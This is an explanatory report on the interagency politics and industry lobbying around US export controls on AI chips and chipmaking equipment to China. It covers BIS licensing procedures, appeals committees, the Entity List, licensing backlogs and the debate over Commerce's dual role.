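# Interagency Politics and Industry Lobbying over US AI Chip Export Policy

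## What is the United States controlling, and which officials have a say?

US export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) hardware require companies to get the government's permission before selling advanced computer chips, or the machines that make them, to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department first applied such controls to the leading AI chips of Nvidia and AMD in August 2022, and two administrations have since tightened, loosened and rewritten them. A Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issues the rules and grants the permissions, but officials from four other departments, White House staff and the president also have a say. Chipmakers, equipment makers, cloud companies and their critics try to influence these officials.

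### Chips, and the machines that make them

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Nvidia, a California company, dominates the market, and AMD is its main American rival. Both design chips and pay factories, mostly in Taiwan, to make them.

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers using an enormous body of text or images, and developers can finish in weeks or months only by splitting the work among thousands of connected chips. Running the finished model also takes chips, since every request uses some processing time and a long task uses a great deal. Export officials therefore have to consider how many chips a buyer can get and how well they connect, as well as how fast each one is. Nvidia first responded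 to the controls by making two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

BIS measures a chip's arithmetic speed by its "total processing performance." Nvidia's H200 belongs to a class of chips that score under 21,000. A November 2026 rule restricts data centers that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million in combined processing performance. Exceeding that limit takes more than 570 chips of the H200's class.

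The policy also covers chipmaking equipment. Chip factories use some machines to print circuit patterns on silicon with light, others to lay down films of material a few atoms thick, and others to etch parts of those films away. A country with enough of the best machines could make its own AI chips and ignore a ban on buying them. American companies sell many of these tools, and China has been a large customer. The Congressional Research Service puts US equipment exports to China, excluding sales through third countries, at $1.4 billion in 2014, $6.8 billion in 2021 and $4.2 billion in 2024. Dutch and Japanese companies also supply the Chinese market, so they could gain the sales that American companies lose under a purely American ban. For this reason, a bill that senators and a representative introduced in April 2026 combines tighter US limits with an effort to get allies to align their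 own, as FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes.

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting time on chips in, say, a Malaysian data center, which export lawyers call remote access. In diversion, a middleman buys chips lawfully and passes them on to someone who is not allowed to buy them. Remote access and diversion both became central to the politics in 2026.

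### The instruments

Nearly all US controls on AI chips rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives the president authority over exports of "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) notes that ECRA has no expiration date, unlike the laws before it. The previous statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the system going for years by declaring a national emergency. US controls can also cover foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content, and BIS has extended them to chips that foreign factories make with American technology or tools.

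The broadest instrument is the published rule, which amends the Export Administration Regulations that BIS administers. A rule sets technical thresholds, names destinations and specifies when exporters need a license. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and take comments first. An "interim final rule" takes effect at once and BIS takes comments afterward, so a company that wants to change the text has good reason to contact officials before publication.

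An export license is permission for a particular sale or transfer. The standard officials use to review applications can matter as much as the list of controlled goods. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless they see a strong reason to approve, while case-by-case review starts without that presumption. Some lawyers regard the presumption as a ban in practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in 2023 that it leaves room for individual approvals. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The chips stayed on the control list, and sellers still needed licenses. They also had to meet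 new conditions, including a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. BIS still expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they do not face a presumption of denial.

The Entity List restricts exports to specific foreign organizations that officials consider involved in, or at risk of involvement in, activity contrary to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a license to sell them controlled goods. The End-User Review Committee, with members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury, decides which organizations to list, and it does not have to find that anyone broke the law. In November 2026 it added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and six other firms because of a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies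 to Entity List* (2026) observes that the notice adding them contains no finding that diversion had occurred.

A list of names is weak because companies can reorganize. The Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei sold its Honor phone business in 2020, and Honor could buy American technology again because BIS never listed it. BIS wrote a rule in September 2025 to cover affiliates of listed firms automatically, then suspended it that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule on hold until January 10, 2027.

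BIS can impose a license requirement on a specific company immediately, without publishing a rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter. When Nvidia received one in August 2022, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) described such letters as rare. The government did not formally announce the restrictions, and investors learned of them from Nvidia's securities filing. Nvidia's shares fell 6.5 percent in after-hours trading and AMD's fell 3.7 percent (McGregor, 2022, *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*).

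### The officials and what they tend to want

BIS is part of the Commerce Department, whose other offices help American companies sell abroad. Commerce officials usually give more weight to lost sales than officials at other agencies do. But BIS also employs agents who investigate illegal exports, so "pro-business" doesn't describe the whole agency well.

The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications alongside the Commerce Department. Defense officials tend to ask what the Chinese military could do with an item and to favor refusal. The State Department also licenses weapons exports itself. On chips, its diplomats worry about relations with Beijing and with allies, whose cooperation on equipment Washington needs. Energy takes part because of its nuclear expertise, and it also runs some of the government's largest supercomputers. A new secretary can change these tendencies.

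Treasury administers economic sanctions and the rules on American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. Its officials normally think about markets and the wider economic relationship with China, which might suggest a preference for looser controls. Yet the press release Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the tightening of November 2026 as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. It is an odd thing for an agency to write about its own rule, and it is good evidence that the department whose name is on a regulation may not be the one that drove it. ("Super intelligence," or SI, is the term that a Trump executive order substituted for AI in official documents.)

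The US Trade Representative, the president's trade negotiator, does not grant or refuse export licenses but is involved through tariffs and trade complaints. In December 2025, the office found China's policies on older types of chips unfair enough to justify US trade action, according to Legis1. It usually focuses on bargaining leverage and American producers. The intelligence agencies assess who is behind a buyer and how the chips would be used, but they have no vote on the outcome. Investigators at the Homeland Security and Justice departments handle criminal violations.

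The National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy, sits above the departments. In practice, "NSC" often refers to its White House staff, whose job is to bring the departments to a common position, though they can also push one of their own. Under the November 2026 rule, the commerce secretary may add countries to the license requirement after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser, who heads the NSC staff. The president can overrule all of these officials because ECRA assigns the authority to the president.

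Congress gave the president that authority and can take it back. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee handle export control legislation, while the House Select Committee on China investigates and publicizes but cannot send bills to the floor. Legislators mostly conduct oversight. Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* describes a February 2026 letter in which the chairmen of the two House committees, John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, pressed State and Commerce to restrict equipment sales. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats demanded Commerce's records on Megaspeed in November 2026. One pending bill, H.R. 6875, would generally forbid licenses for certain chips to China unless Congress approved each one by joint resolution.

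### The main decisions, 2022 to 2026

The entries through September 2025 mostly follow the Congressional Research Service's chronology, but the date of the first rule comes from Bureau of Industry and Security (2023). The chronology dates the H20 restriction to May 2025, but Nvidia disclosed it in April, as Fortune (2025) reported.

- August 2022: BIS tells Nvidia and AMD that they need licenses to sell their top AI chips to China and Russia.
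- October 7, 2022: BIS issues the first broad rule on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China.
- October 2023: BIS rewrites the thresholds to catch the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below them.
- December 2024: BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, along with more chipmaking tools, and adds 140 Chinese and China-linked organizations to the Entity List.
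- January 15, 2025: In its last week, the Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorts countries into three tiers.
- April 2025: The Trump administration requires a license for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet the 2023 limits.
- May 13, 2025: BIS announces that it is rescinding the diffusion rule.
- July and August 2025: The administration reverses itself on the H20 and approves sales on terms that give the government 15 percent of the proceeds.
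- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the stronger H200 in return for a 25 percent payment.
- January 15, 2026: BIS puts H200-class chips under case-by-case review.
- November 19, 2026: A new rule restricts remote access by Chinese companies, requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies, and formally removes the diffusion rule.
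- November 23, 2026: Commerce announces that Megaspeed and six related or similar firms are joining the Entity List.

### Why the subject is political

The costs of an export control fall on a few companies, which can measure them. In 2022 Nvidia told investors that the new license requirement put up to $400 million of sales at risk. The H20 decision cost it more. Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of Nvidia's filings records a $4.5 billion charge for unsold inventory and purchase commitments, compared with about $50 million of revenue under the licenses that followed. Sums this large give a company strong reason to hire lobbyists and send its chief executive to the White House.

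Nobody can calculate the benefits of the controls in the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies its restrictions by the danger that China and other rivals could use AI to develop weapons, conduct cyberattacks and spread disinformation. If the controls prevent these harms, the American public and US allies each benefit a little, but no one can identify the attacks that were prevented. Specialists disagree even about the controls' more immediate effects. A commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, finds that the controls have made limited progress in holding back Chinese AI and have clearly spurred China's effort to make its own chips. McGuire, in *Protecting the Foundation*, told a House subcommittee that controls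 on chips and equipment are among the most powerful tools Washington has in the technological competition. Both could be right, since a powerful tool can have gaps, but neither gives legislators a figure to compare with Nvidia's.

The division has exceptions. American buyers of scarce AI chips are fairly easy to identify, and they gain directly when fewer chips go to China. The January 2026 rule protects them by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay US orders. A Senate amendment proposed in 2025 would have gone further by giving Americans the first right to buy. The government also has a financial interest, because the Treasury stands to collect money from sales that officials might otherwise refuse.

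Courts have so far settled little of this. ECRA forbids fees for considering an export license. The administration collects its 25 percent charge on the H200 as an import tariff, and the Congressional Research Service considers it an open question whether the charge breaks that ban. The companies that pay the charge are the obvious plaintiffs, but they may not want to win, because the government could respond by denying the licenses. Two Nvidia shareholders went to a Delaware court in January 2026, but they asked only to see the company's records.

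## How is a license decided, and what happens when agencies disagree?

Because courts have settled so little, what a chip company may sell to China depends on a licensing procedure inside the executive branch. President Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), issued as Executive Order 12981, established the procedure. Later orders amended it, and officials now apply the version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* (Part 750 of the export regulations). State, Defense and Energy may review any application and appeal decisions that go against them, but a Commerce official chairs every stage before the president.

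### Filing and referral

The exporter files an application, and BIS registers it once it is complete. Officials then have 90 calendar days from registration to resolve the application or refer it to the president.

BIS has nine days for its first step. It can approve the application, announce that it intends to deny it, ask for missing information, send it back because the sale needs no license, or refer it to the other departments. They can waive whole categories that don't interest them. (The regulation also still lists the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which merged into the State Department in 1999.)

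Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite both a law and a regulation. If it misses the deadline, or objects without the required reasons and citations, it counts as having no objection to whatever BIS decides. If BIS itself takes more than 90 days, the exporter does not get the license by default, and Clinton's order creates no right to enforce its terms in court.

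The January 2026 change in the review standard for the H200 mattered to Defense as well as to Nvidia, probably because an agency that objects to a license must cite a regulation. An objecting agency can no longer rely on the presumption of denial and has to show what is wrong with a particular buyer or use.

### The appeals

When the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, and a department that dislikes the result can appeal upward three times.

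| Body | Chair | Members with a say | How it decides | Time to decide | Next appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | A civil servant whom the commerce secretary appoints | Staff of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy | The chair decides alone, with a few exceptions | 14 days after the departments' answers are due | Within 5 days, by a Senate-confirmed official |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretary of commerce for export administration | Assistant secretaries of the same four departments, or their deputies | Majority vote | 11 days from the appeal | Within 5 days, by the head of a department |
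| Export Administration Review Board | Secretary of commerce | The four secretaries, or their acting heads or deputies | Majority vote | 11 days from the appeal | Within 5 days, by the head of a department |
| President | None | None | Alone | No deadline | None |

Military and intelligence representatives attend the three committees but cannot vote. A Pentagon staff expert who thinks a license is a mistake has to persuade a political appointee to sign a written appeal within five days. The secretary has to sign any further appeal. If either post is vacant, an acting official can sign.

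In Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to June 2021, explained that the chair hears the four departments' recommendations and then decides. The committee takes a majority vote only on commercial communications satellites, certain jet engine technology, and technologies that the government has identified as "emerging and foundational" under ECRA. AI chips do not appear to be in that last group. By September 2023, BIS had used the ECRA provision for 46 technologies, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. The controls on 45 of them were multilateral, and the one unilateral control had expired. By contrast, the United States imposed the October 2022 chip controls unilaterally.

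Kim also explained that if the Advisory Committee splits evenly, the Operating Committee chair's decision stands. This gives the chair a considerable advantage, because a department that wants to reverse an approval needs three of the four votes. If Commerce backs the chair, Defense has to win over both State and Energy.

### An application for 10,000 H200s

Suppose Nvidia applies to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company. BIS favors the sale, Defense opposes it, and every stage takes the full time allowed.

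- Day 0: BIS registers the application.
- Day 9: BIS refers it to State, Defense and Energy.
- Day 19: The departments reach their deadline for telling BIS what information is missing. Nobody asks for anything.
- Day 39: State and Energy recommend approval with conditions. Defense recommends denial because it believes the buyer also works for the Chinese military, and it cites its legal grounds.
- Day 53: The Operating Committee's chair approves the sale with conditions.
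- Day 58: A Senate-confirmed Defense official signs an appeal.
- Day 69: The Advisory Committee votes. State has changed its mind and joins Defense, while Commerce and Energy vote to approve. The tie leaves the chair's approval in place.
- Day 74: The secretary of defense signs an appeal to the Review Board.
- Day 85: The secretary of state disagrees with the department's own assistant secretary and sides with Commerce and Energy. The Board approves the sale by three votes to one.
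- Day 90: The secretary of defense appeals to the president.

The stages add up to exactly 90 days. After that, the president can take as long as the president likes.

Nvidia has only a small formal role in this process. It can present information in person at an open session of the Operating Committee, but only departments can appeal from one committee to the next. Kim notes that a company learns the outcome but not what each department argued.

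Suppose instead that the chair sided with Defense on day 53 and no department appealed. BIS would have until day 58 to notify Nvidia that it intended to deny the license, and Nvidia would then have 20 days to respond. Unless BIS told Nvidia that it had changed its mind, the denial would become final 45 days after the notice, on day 103 at the latest. Nvidia would then have another 45 days to file its own appeal.

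### What stops the clock

Few contested applications are likely to keep to this calendar, because the regulation excludes several kinds of delay from the count. The delay that can vary most in length is the wait for a reply to a request for information. If Defense had asked on day 19 who the buyer's customers were, and Nvidia had taken three weeks to find out, every later date would have come three weeks later. BIS can also suspend the count after a notice of intent to deny, while the exporter renegotiates the deal with its foreign customer.

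The count also stops while American officials investigate a buyer before shipment (a "pre-license check") or while the State Department seeks a foreign government's assurance about how the buyer will use the goods. Both exclusions have conditions. For example, officials must request a pre-license check within five days of deciding they need one, and must report their analysis within five days. Consultations with other governments also stop the count if an international arrangement requires them.

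BIS can end the count by returning an application without action, since a resubmission counts as a new application. In fiscal year 2023, it returned 13 percent of applications and denied only 2 percent.

### How often do the departments fight?

Formal disputes are rare. According to its *FY 2022 Annual Report*, the Bureau of Industry and Security processed 40,765 applications in fiscal year 2022, of which the Operating Committee reviewed 446 and the Advisory Committee 33. The following year, applications fell to 37,943, but the Operating Committee's cases rose to 614, and 45 of those went on to the Advisory Committee. In both years, between 1 and 2 percent of applications reached the Operating Committee, and about 7 percent of those reached the Advisory Committee. Kim gives similar proportions for earlier years and says that departments rarely take a case to the Review Board.

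These numbers are hard to interpret. A low rate of appeal could mean that the departments usually accept the chair's reasoning, or that finding a Senate-confirmed official to sign within five days is too much work for one license. The count of first-stage disputes, on the other hand, may overstate disagreement. Some reviewing officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that they had recommended denial just to start a dispute, because BIS would then share more information about the buyer (*Export Controls*, 2025). BIS processes applications in one computer system, sends them to the departments through another, and keeps its reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few officials outside BIS can open. Energy Department officials told GAO that they sometimes did not know a report existed.

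GAO also examined a complaint from Defense that BIS had removed conditions agreed by the Operating Committee from seven licenses. Defense officials found out only when they looked up old licenses as precedents. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven. It said that in three cases the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made, and in two they concerned goods or uses that were not part of the sale. BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to send such disagreements to the committees. GAO was not convinced that this would help, since the committee had already ruled in these cases. Seven licenses are very few among tens of thousands, and BIS's explanations may be right, but a department that accepts a sale because of its conditions needs to know that they will stay in place. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult the other departments before changing agreed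 conditions.

Critics in Congress have a larger objection, that Commerce is both a party to the dispute and its judge. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reviewed BIS in 2023 and recommended that the Operating Committee decide by majority vote, especially on exports to China. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for "Win-At-All-Costs" Approach*, the House committee found that decisions without consensus rose 60 percent over fiscal years 2017 to 2019. The firm expected majority voting to make it harder for companies to win licenses through escalation.

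Kim had defended the existing arrangement in 2021, after Congress considered an amendment that, in Kim's view, would have let one department dominate. Kim wrote that the vast majority of the chair's decisions followed unanimous recommendations, and that when the chair did overrule Defense, it was because the facts or the regulations did not support a denial. Kim is a former chair and not a neutral source, but the two accounts are compatible, because split decisions can rise by 60 percent and still be uncommon.

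Kim's argument depends on comparing the chair to a judge, who applies the rules as written and leaves it to others to change them. The comparison works best when the rules are clear. Kim concedes that after 2019 the rules on Huawei and Chinese military buyers did not clearly settle what officials should approve, and that the committees then had to handle a massive number of cases. Case-by-case review of the H200 has the same weakness. The January 2026 rule has conditions that a chair can check, but deciding whether a Chinese cloud company is too close to the military takes judgment, so the outcome depends a good deal on who decides.

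### Different votes for the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee (ERC) follows its own rules, set out in the regulation reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. Commerce also chairs this committee, but the chair cannot decide alone. The committee needs a majority vote to add a company to the Entity List and a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry.

Any committee member can propose a listing, and the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all members agree to wait. A department that loses the vote can appeal to the Advisory Committee, the Review Board and the president. If the members don't reach a majority in time, the matter moves up a level automatically, so Commerce lacks the advantage it has in a licensing dispute, where a tie preserves the chair's decision.

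Removing a company from the list requires a unanimous vote in the ERC, so one department can block it there. A department that wants the company removed can then appeal to two higher bodies, which decide by majority, and the regulation expressly accepts their decisions even when members dissent. The company itself can only request removal, and it cannot appeal the answer through BIS's ordinary procedure.

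A final decision to list a company counts as every department's consent to publish the listing, so the notice does not need another round of review. But the 30 days begin only when the Commerce chair circulates the proposal, and BIS drafts the notice after the decision. The regulation sets no deadline for circulating the proposal or drafting the notice. That gap is relevant to Megaspeed, which was not added to the list until November 2026.

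### Decisions outside license review

Officials can also settle a question before any exporter applies, by changing the regulations. The votes and deadlines in Clinton's order are for license applications, while changes to the regulations go through a separate interagency review. Even a unanimous ERC can only recommend a change beyond its lists. According to Kim, export officials spent decades telling dissatisfied departments to get the rule changed instead of fighting over individual licenses. That advice is sensible for any side because one rule can decide hundreds of later applications, as the January 2026 rule on the H200 did in the exporters' favor.

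"Is informed" letters are faster still. The ERC can vote to send one, which a Commerce official then signs. But BIS also sends letters on its own authority, and Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objects that Defense and State have no say in those. In the speech published as *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, 2026), he also complained that a letter can bind one company while its competitor sells freely. His bill, H.R. 8284, would require BIS to turn the letters into public rules and would give State, Defense and Energy permanent seats in the decisions.

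A president can act without waiting for an appeal or even a rule. Trump announced the H200 decision the month before BIS amended the regulations. But Commerce still has to draft and publish what the president wants. According to unnamed sources in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), Trump had approved new curbs three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held them up.

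### The backlog of 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 37 days to process a license application in fiscal year 2022 and 38 in fiscal year 2023. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives averages of 60 days for calendar year 2024 and 62 for 2025. BIS officials point out that 62 days is well within the 90-day limit, and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed work in late 2025.

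Critics prefer to compare 62 with 38, as the Senate Banking Committee (2026) did in a July letter to BIS that blamed the bureau's current leadership and noted that Commerce had lost about a fifth of its staff. According to BIS's figures, however, almost all of the increase had happened by 2024, before Trump returned to office. The change in 2025 is clearer in the number of applications BIS finished, which was about 30,500, a fifth fewer than in fiscal year 2023.

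The average processing time is a poor guide to how long chip licenses take. BIS calculates it only from applications it has processed, so one that has sat untouched for a year does not raise it. The average also includes many easier applications. In fiscal year 2023, about a third of all applications were for less sensitive military items, such as aircraft parts, and BIS approved 92 percent of those.

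The trouble in 2025 began with a pause in licensing. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) cites an industry association's account from that February that James Rockas, then the acting head of BIS, had asked to review licenses "to ensure policy alignment," and that licensing officers had put some on hold. Lawyers said that BIS employees could not tell them when the pause would end. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports, based on one unnamed person and photographs of a licensing officer's procedures document, that officers had orders to suspend all processing and that the pause lasted months. Jeffrey Kessler took over the bureau in March 2025. Some staff accused him of micromanaging, according to Marine Link, which received no response to its request for comment.

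Two surveys describe exporters' experience afterward. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed 31 exporters, most of them semiconductor firms, between January and March 2026. Of those that answered, 56 percent reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22 percent reported averages within the legal limit. The median was 210 days for firms with China as a main market and 135 days for the rest, though the second group had only seven firms. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) found some applications still pending after one to two years. Only 30 percent of its respondents thought that BIS largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47 percent for the other export control agencies.

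Both samples consist of companies that want faster approvals, and CSIS warns that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply, so the figures don't show how long a typical application takes. They are better evidence that some long delays exist. Several of CSIS's respondents independently said the delays arose because applications for China had reached the final approval stage and were waiting for guidance from BIS's leaders.

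If this is right, BIS can hold an application indefinitely without facing an appeal. A department has five days to appeal a decision, but it has nothing to appeal if BIS neither approves nor denies the application. Holding an application can thus have the effect of a denial, but the exporter does not get the notice, the reasons or the 45 days to contest it that come with a denial.

BIS's leaders can apparently speed up decisions as well. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November 2026, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to hurry H200 approvals. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, which relays the claim without having confirmed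 it. The Operating Committee's chair may overrule an objection, and the objecting department can then appeal. But issuing the license without sending the dispute to the committee would break the regulation, because the department would lose its chance to appeal.

Companies have adapted to a process that depends heavily on a few people. In CSIS's survey, 40 percent of respondents had hired outside consultants or lawyers to help them get licenses. Several had chosen law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out where their applications stood.

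## Why does the department that promotes trade also control exports?

The Commerce Department houses both the BIS officials whom exporters hire lawyers to reach and the trade specialists who help those exporters find customers abroad. Critics have called this a conflict of interest for about 40 years. Congress responded by separating export control from trade promotion within the department, but it never took export controls away from Commerce.

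### How Commerce got the job

Export controls began partly as a way to manage the American economy. When Congress created a lasting peacetime system in 1949, it recognized three reasons to restrict an export: national security, foreign policy, and keeping scarce goods at home, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*. Commerce was a sensible choice to judge shortages, and its trade bureau had taken on export control work in 1941, according to the International Trade Administration's *Brief History*.

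President Carter's *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1979* (1979) made the commerce secretary responsible for both "export development" and "export controls." From January 1980, the new International Trade Administration (ITA) handled both for the secretary, so the officials who promoted sales and those who refused them answered to the same under secretary.

Many in Congress disliked this. In 1983, 19 senators from both parties introduced a bill to move export controls to an independent Office of Strategic Trade, according to a Senate report in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *JGR/Export Administration* folder. Two rival bills would have given enforcement to the Customs Service. The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* favored the independent agency, but suggested that Commerce should at least have a separate under secretary for export controls. Congress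 created that post in 1985, and in October 1987 export controls moved from ITA to a new Bureau of Export Administration, which became BIS in 2002.

ITA still runs the network of commercial officers abroad and export assistance centers at home. It also administers the laws against unfairly priced imports, so not all of its work is promotion. In fiscal year 2024 it had $611 million, about three times as much as BIS. The administration asked for only $440 million for ITA in fiscal 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Enforcement, Less Trade Promotion Under Proposed ITA Budget*. ITA and BIS have separate leaders and budgets, but both answer to the commerce secretary.

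### What the law asks for

Under ECRA's *Statement of policy* in the U.S. Code, the government is to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy." It may then restrict exports only as far as necessary to keep other countries from making significant military gains that would harm US security, or to significantly further US foreign policy. These requirements would apply to any department that ran the system.

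So an official who counts lost sales is doing what the law requires. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), in its review of BIS, made the narrower accusation that the bureau too often put the commercial interests of single companies ahead of national security. The distinction is fair because a sale can be worth a great deal to one exporter and almost nothing to the American economy. The committee valued licensed exports of controlled goods to China at $1.5 billion in 2021, about 1 percent of US exports to the country.

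In a 2001 speech, the head of the Bureau of Export Administration said that protecting security and promoting trade were not mutually exclusive. They often aren't, but they may be when a license for China is in dispute.

### Do exporters get their way?

Two former officials quoted in the House review described the problem as cultural. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, said BIS struggled to reconcile security with Commerce's aim of promoting exports. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, said it saw itself more as an export promotion agency. Both knew the bureau well, but the cases the review documents are better evidence than insiders' opinions, because both officials favor stricter controls on China and most of the other insiders in the review are unnamed.

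In 2014, Beijing set up a $150 billion fund to build chip factories. In 2015, BIS removed controls on selling certain chipmaking tools to China, including some lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. In 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker called China's policy a threat to the global semiconductor industry. The 2015 change is probably the committee's best example, because BIS made the tools easier to buy just as China's plans became clear. But the other departments normally review changes to the regulations, and the committee mentions no objection from them.

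The case of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese memory chip maker, is more ambiguous. Representative McCaul urged Commerce to put it on the Entity List in 2021, and BIS did so in 2022. The committee blames BIS for delaying for nearly two years a step that "needed only the stroke of a pen." But Commerce can't list a company without a vote that includes other departments, although the committee says that only the Commerce chair can call that vote. The State Department doesn't seem to have been pressing for a vote either. When McCaul asked Secretary of State Antony Blinken about YMTC at a hearing, Blinken appeared not to know of the company.

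The third case concerns enforcement. Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, said in September 2020 that it was still selling to Huawei, although its rival Western Digital had stopped. In April 2023, BIS imposed a $300 million penalty for sales worth more than $1 billion and let Seagate pay in quarterly installments over five years. Some observers told the committee's staff that such a penalty might encourage companies to break the rules and negotiate later. Others said the complexity of the new rules made investigations difficult.

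A commerce secretary also has personal reasons to favor sales, because secretaries get public credit for trade deals and new investment but little for preventing a sale. In his July 2026 testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler praised higher penalties for illegal exports, but also credited tariffs with bringing in hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. BIS runs the national security investigations behind those tariffs, so it now has a role in rebuilding American industry. That role might make officials more protective of technology or more interested in deals. In the CBS News report *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former officials mainly alleged chaos and inaction rather than too much promotion.

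### How often did Commerce override the others?

Defenders of the current system point to the other departments' right to appeal. The House committee's own figures allow a rough test of whether that right restrains Commerce. In fiscal years 2017 to 2019, the Operating Committee's chair decided 412 applications without a consensus among the departments, approving 255 and denying 141. In 60 cases, the decision did not reflect the majority view.

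Even if all 60 were approvals, the chair approved at least 195 other disputed sales without going against a majority. At least one department besides Commerce must normally have supported each of them, and sometimes Defense itself did. The committee describes an application to export controlled technology to a Chinese company on the Entity List for its part in the repression in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense argued for approval because the export was unrelated to the reason for the listing. State had concerns, but BIS granted the license.

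The trend gives the critics more support. Disputed approvals nearly doubled, from 66 in 2017 to 123 in 2019, while disputed denials rose only from 46 to 47. The chair may have become more lenient, or the applications may have changed because Commerce added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019. Decisions against the majority rose only from 18 to 23.

A department also can't appeal a BIS action it doesn't know about. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (1999) concluded that departments had a meaningful opportunity to escalate disputes, but found that BIS's predecessor had issued some licenses without meeting Defense's conditions. In 2025, GAO examined a very similar complaint, about BIS removing conditions after the departments had agreed on them.

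### Technical advice and the revolving door

Export officials need to know what a product can do, who else makes it, and whether a small change would turn a restricted item into an unrestricted one. Companies hold much of this knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security consulted industry through six technical advisory committees in 2004, and it still uses such committees when deciding which new technologies to control. A Pentagon agency in charge of export controls would need the same advice. But companies can also use their knowledge to get around the rules, as Nvidia did when it designed chips to fall just below the 2022 thresholds.

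Officials also use technical knowledge to decide whether an item needs a license at all, and the other departments have less say in that decision. BIS has to ask some of them how to classify an item, but officials told the House committee that it routinely ignored the answers, and the departments can't appeal. If BIS doesn't require a license, Defense never gets an application to object to. In 2020 Lam Research, which makes some of the world's most advanced chipmaking machines, told investors that it didn't need any licenses to sell in China.

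More recently, companies have complained of too little contact with BIS. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that emphasizes enforcement and engages less with industry, which makes it harder for exporters to work out how to comply.

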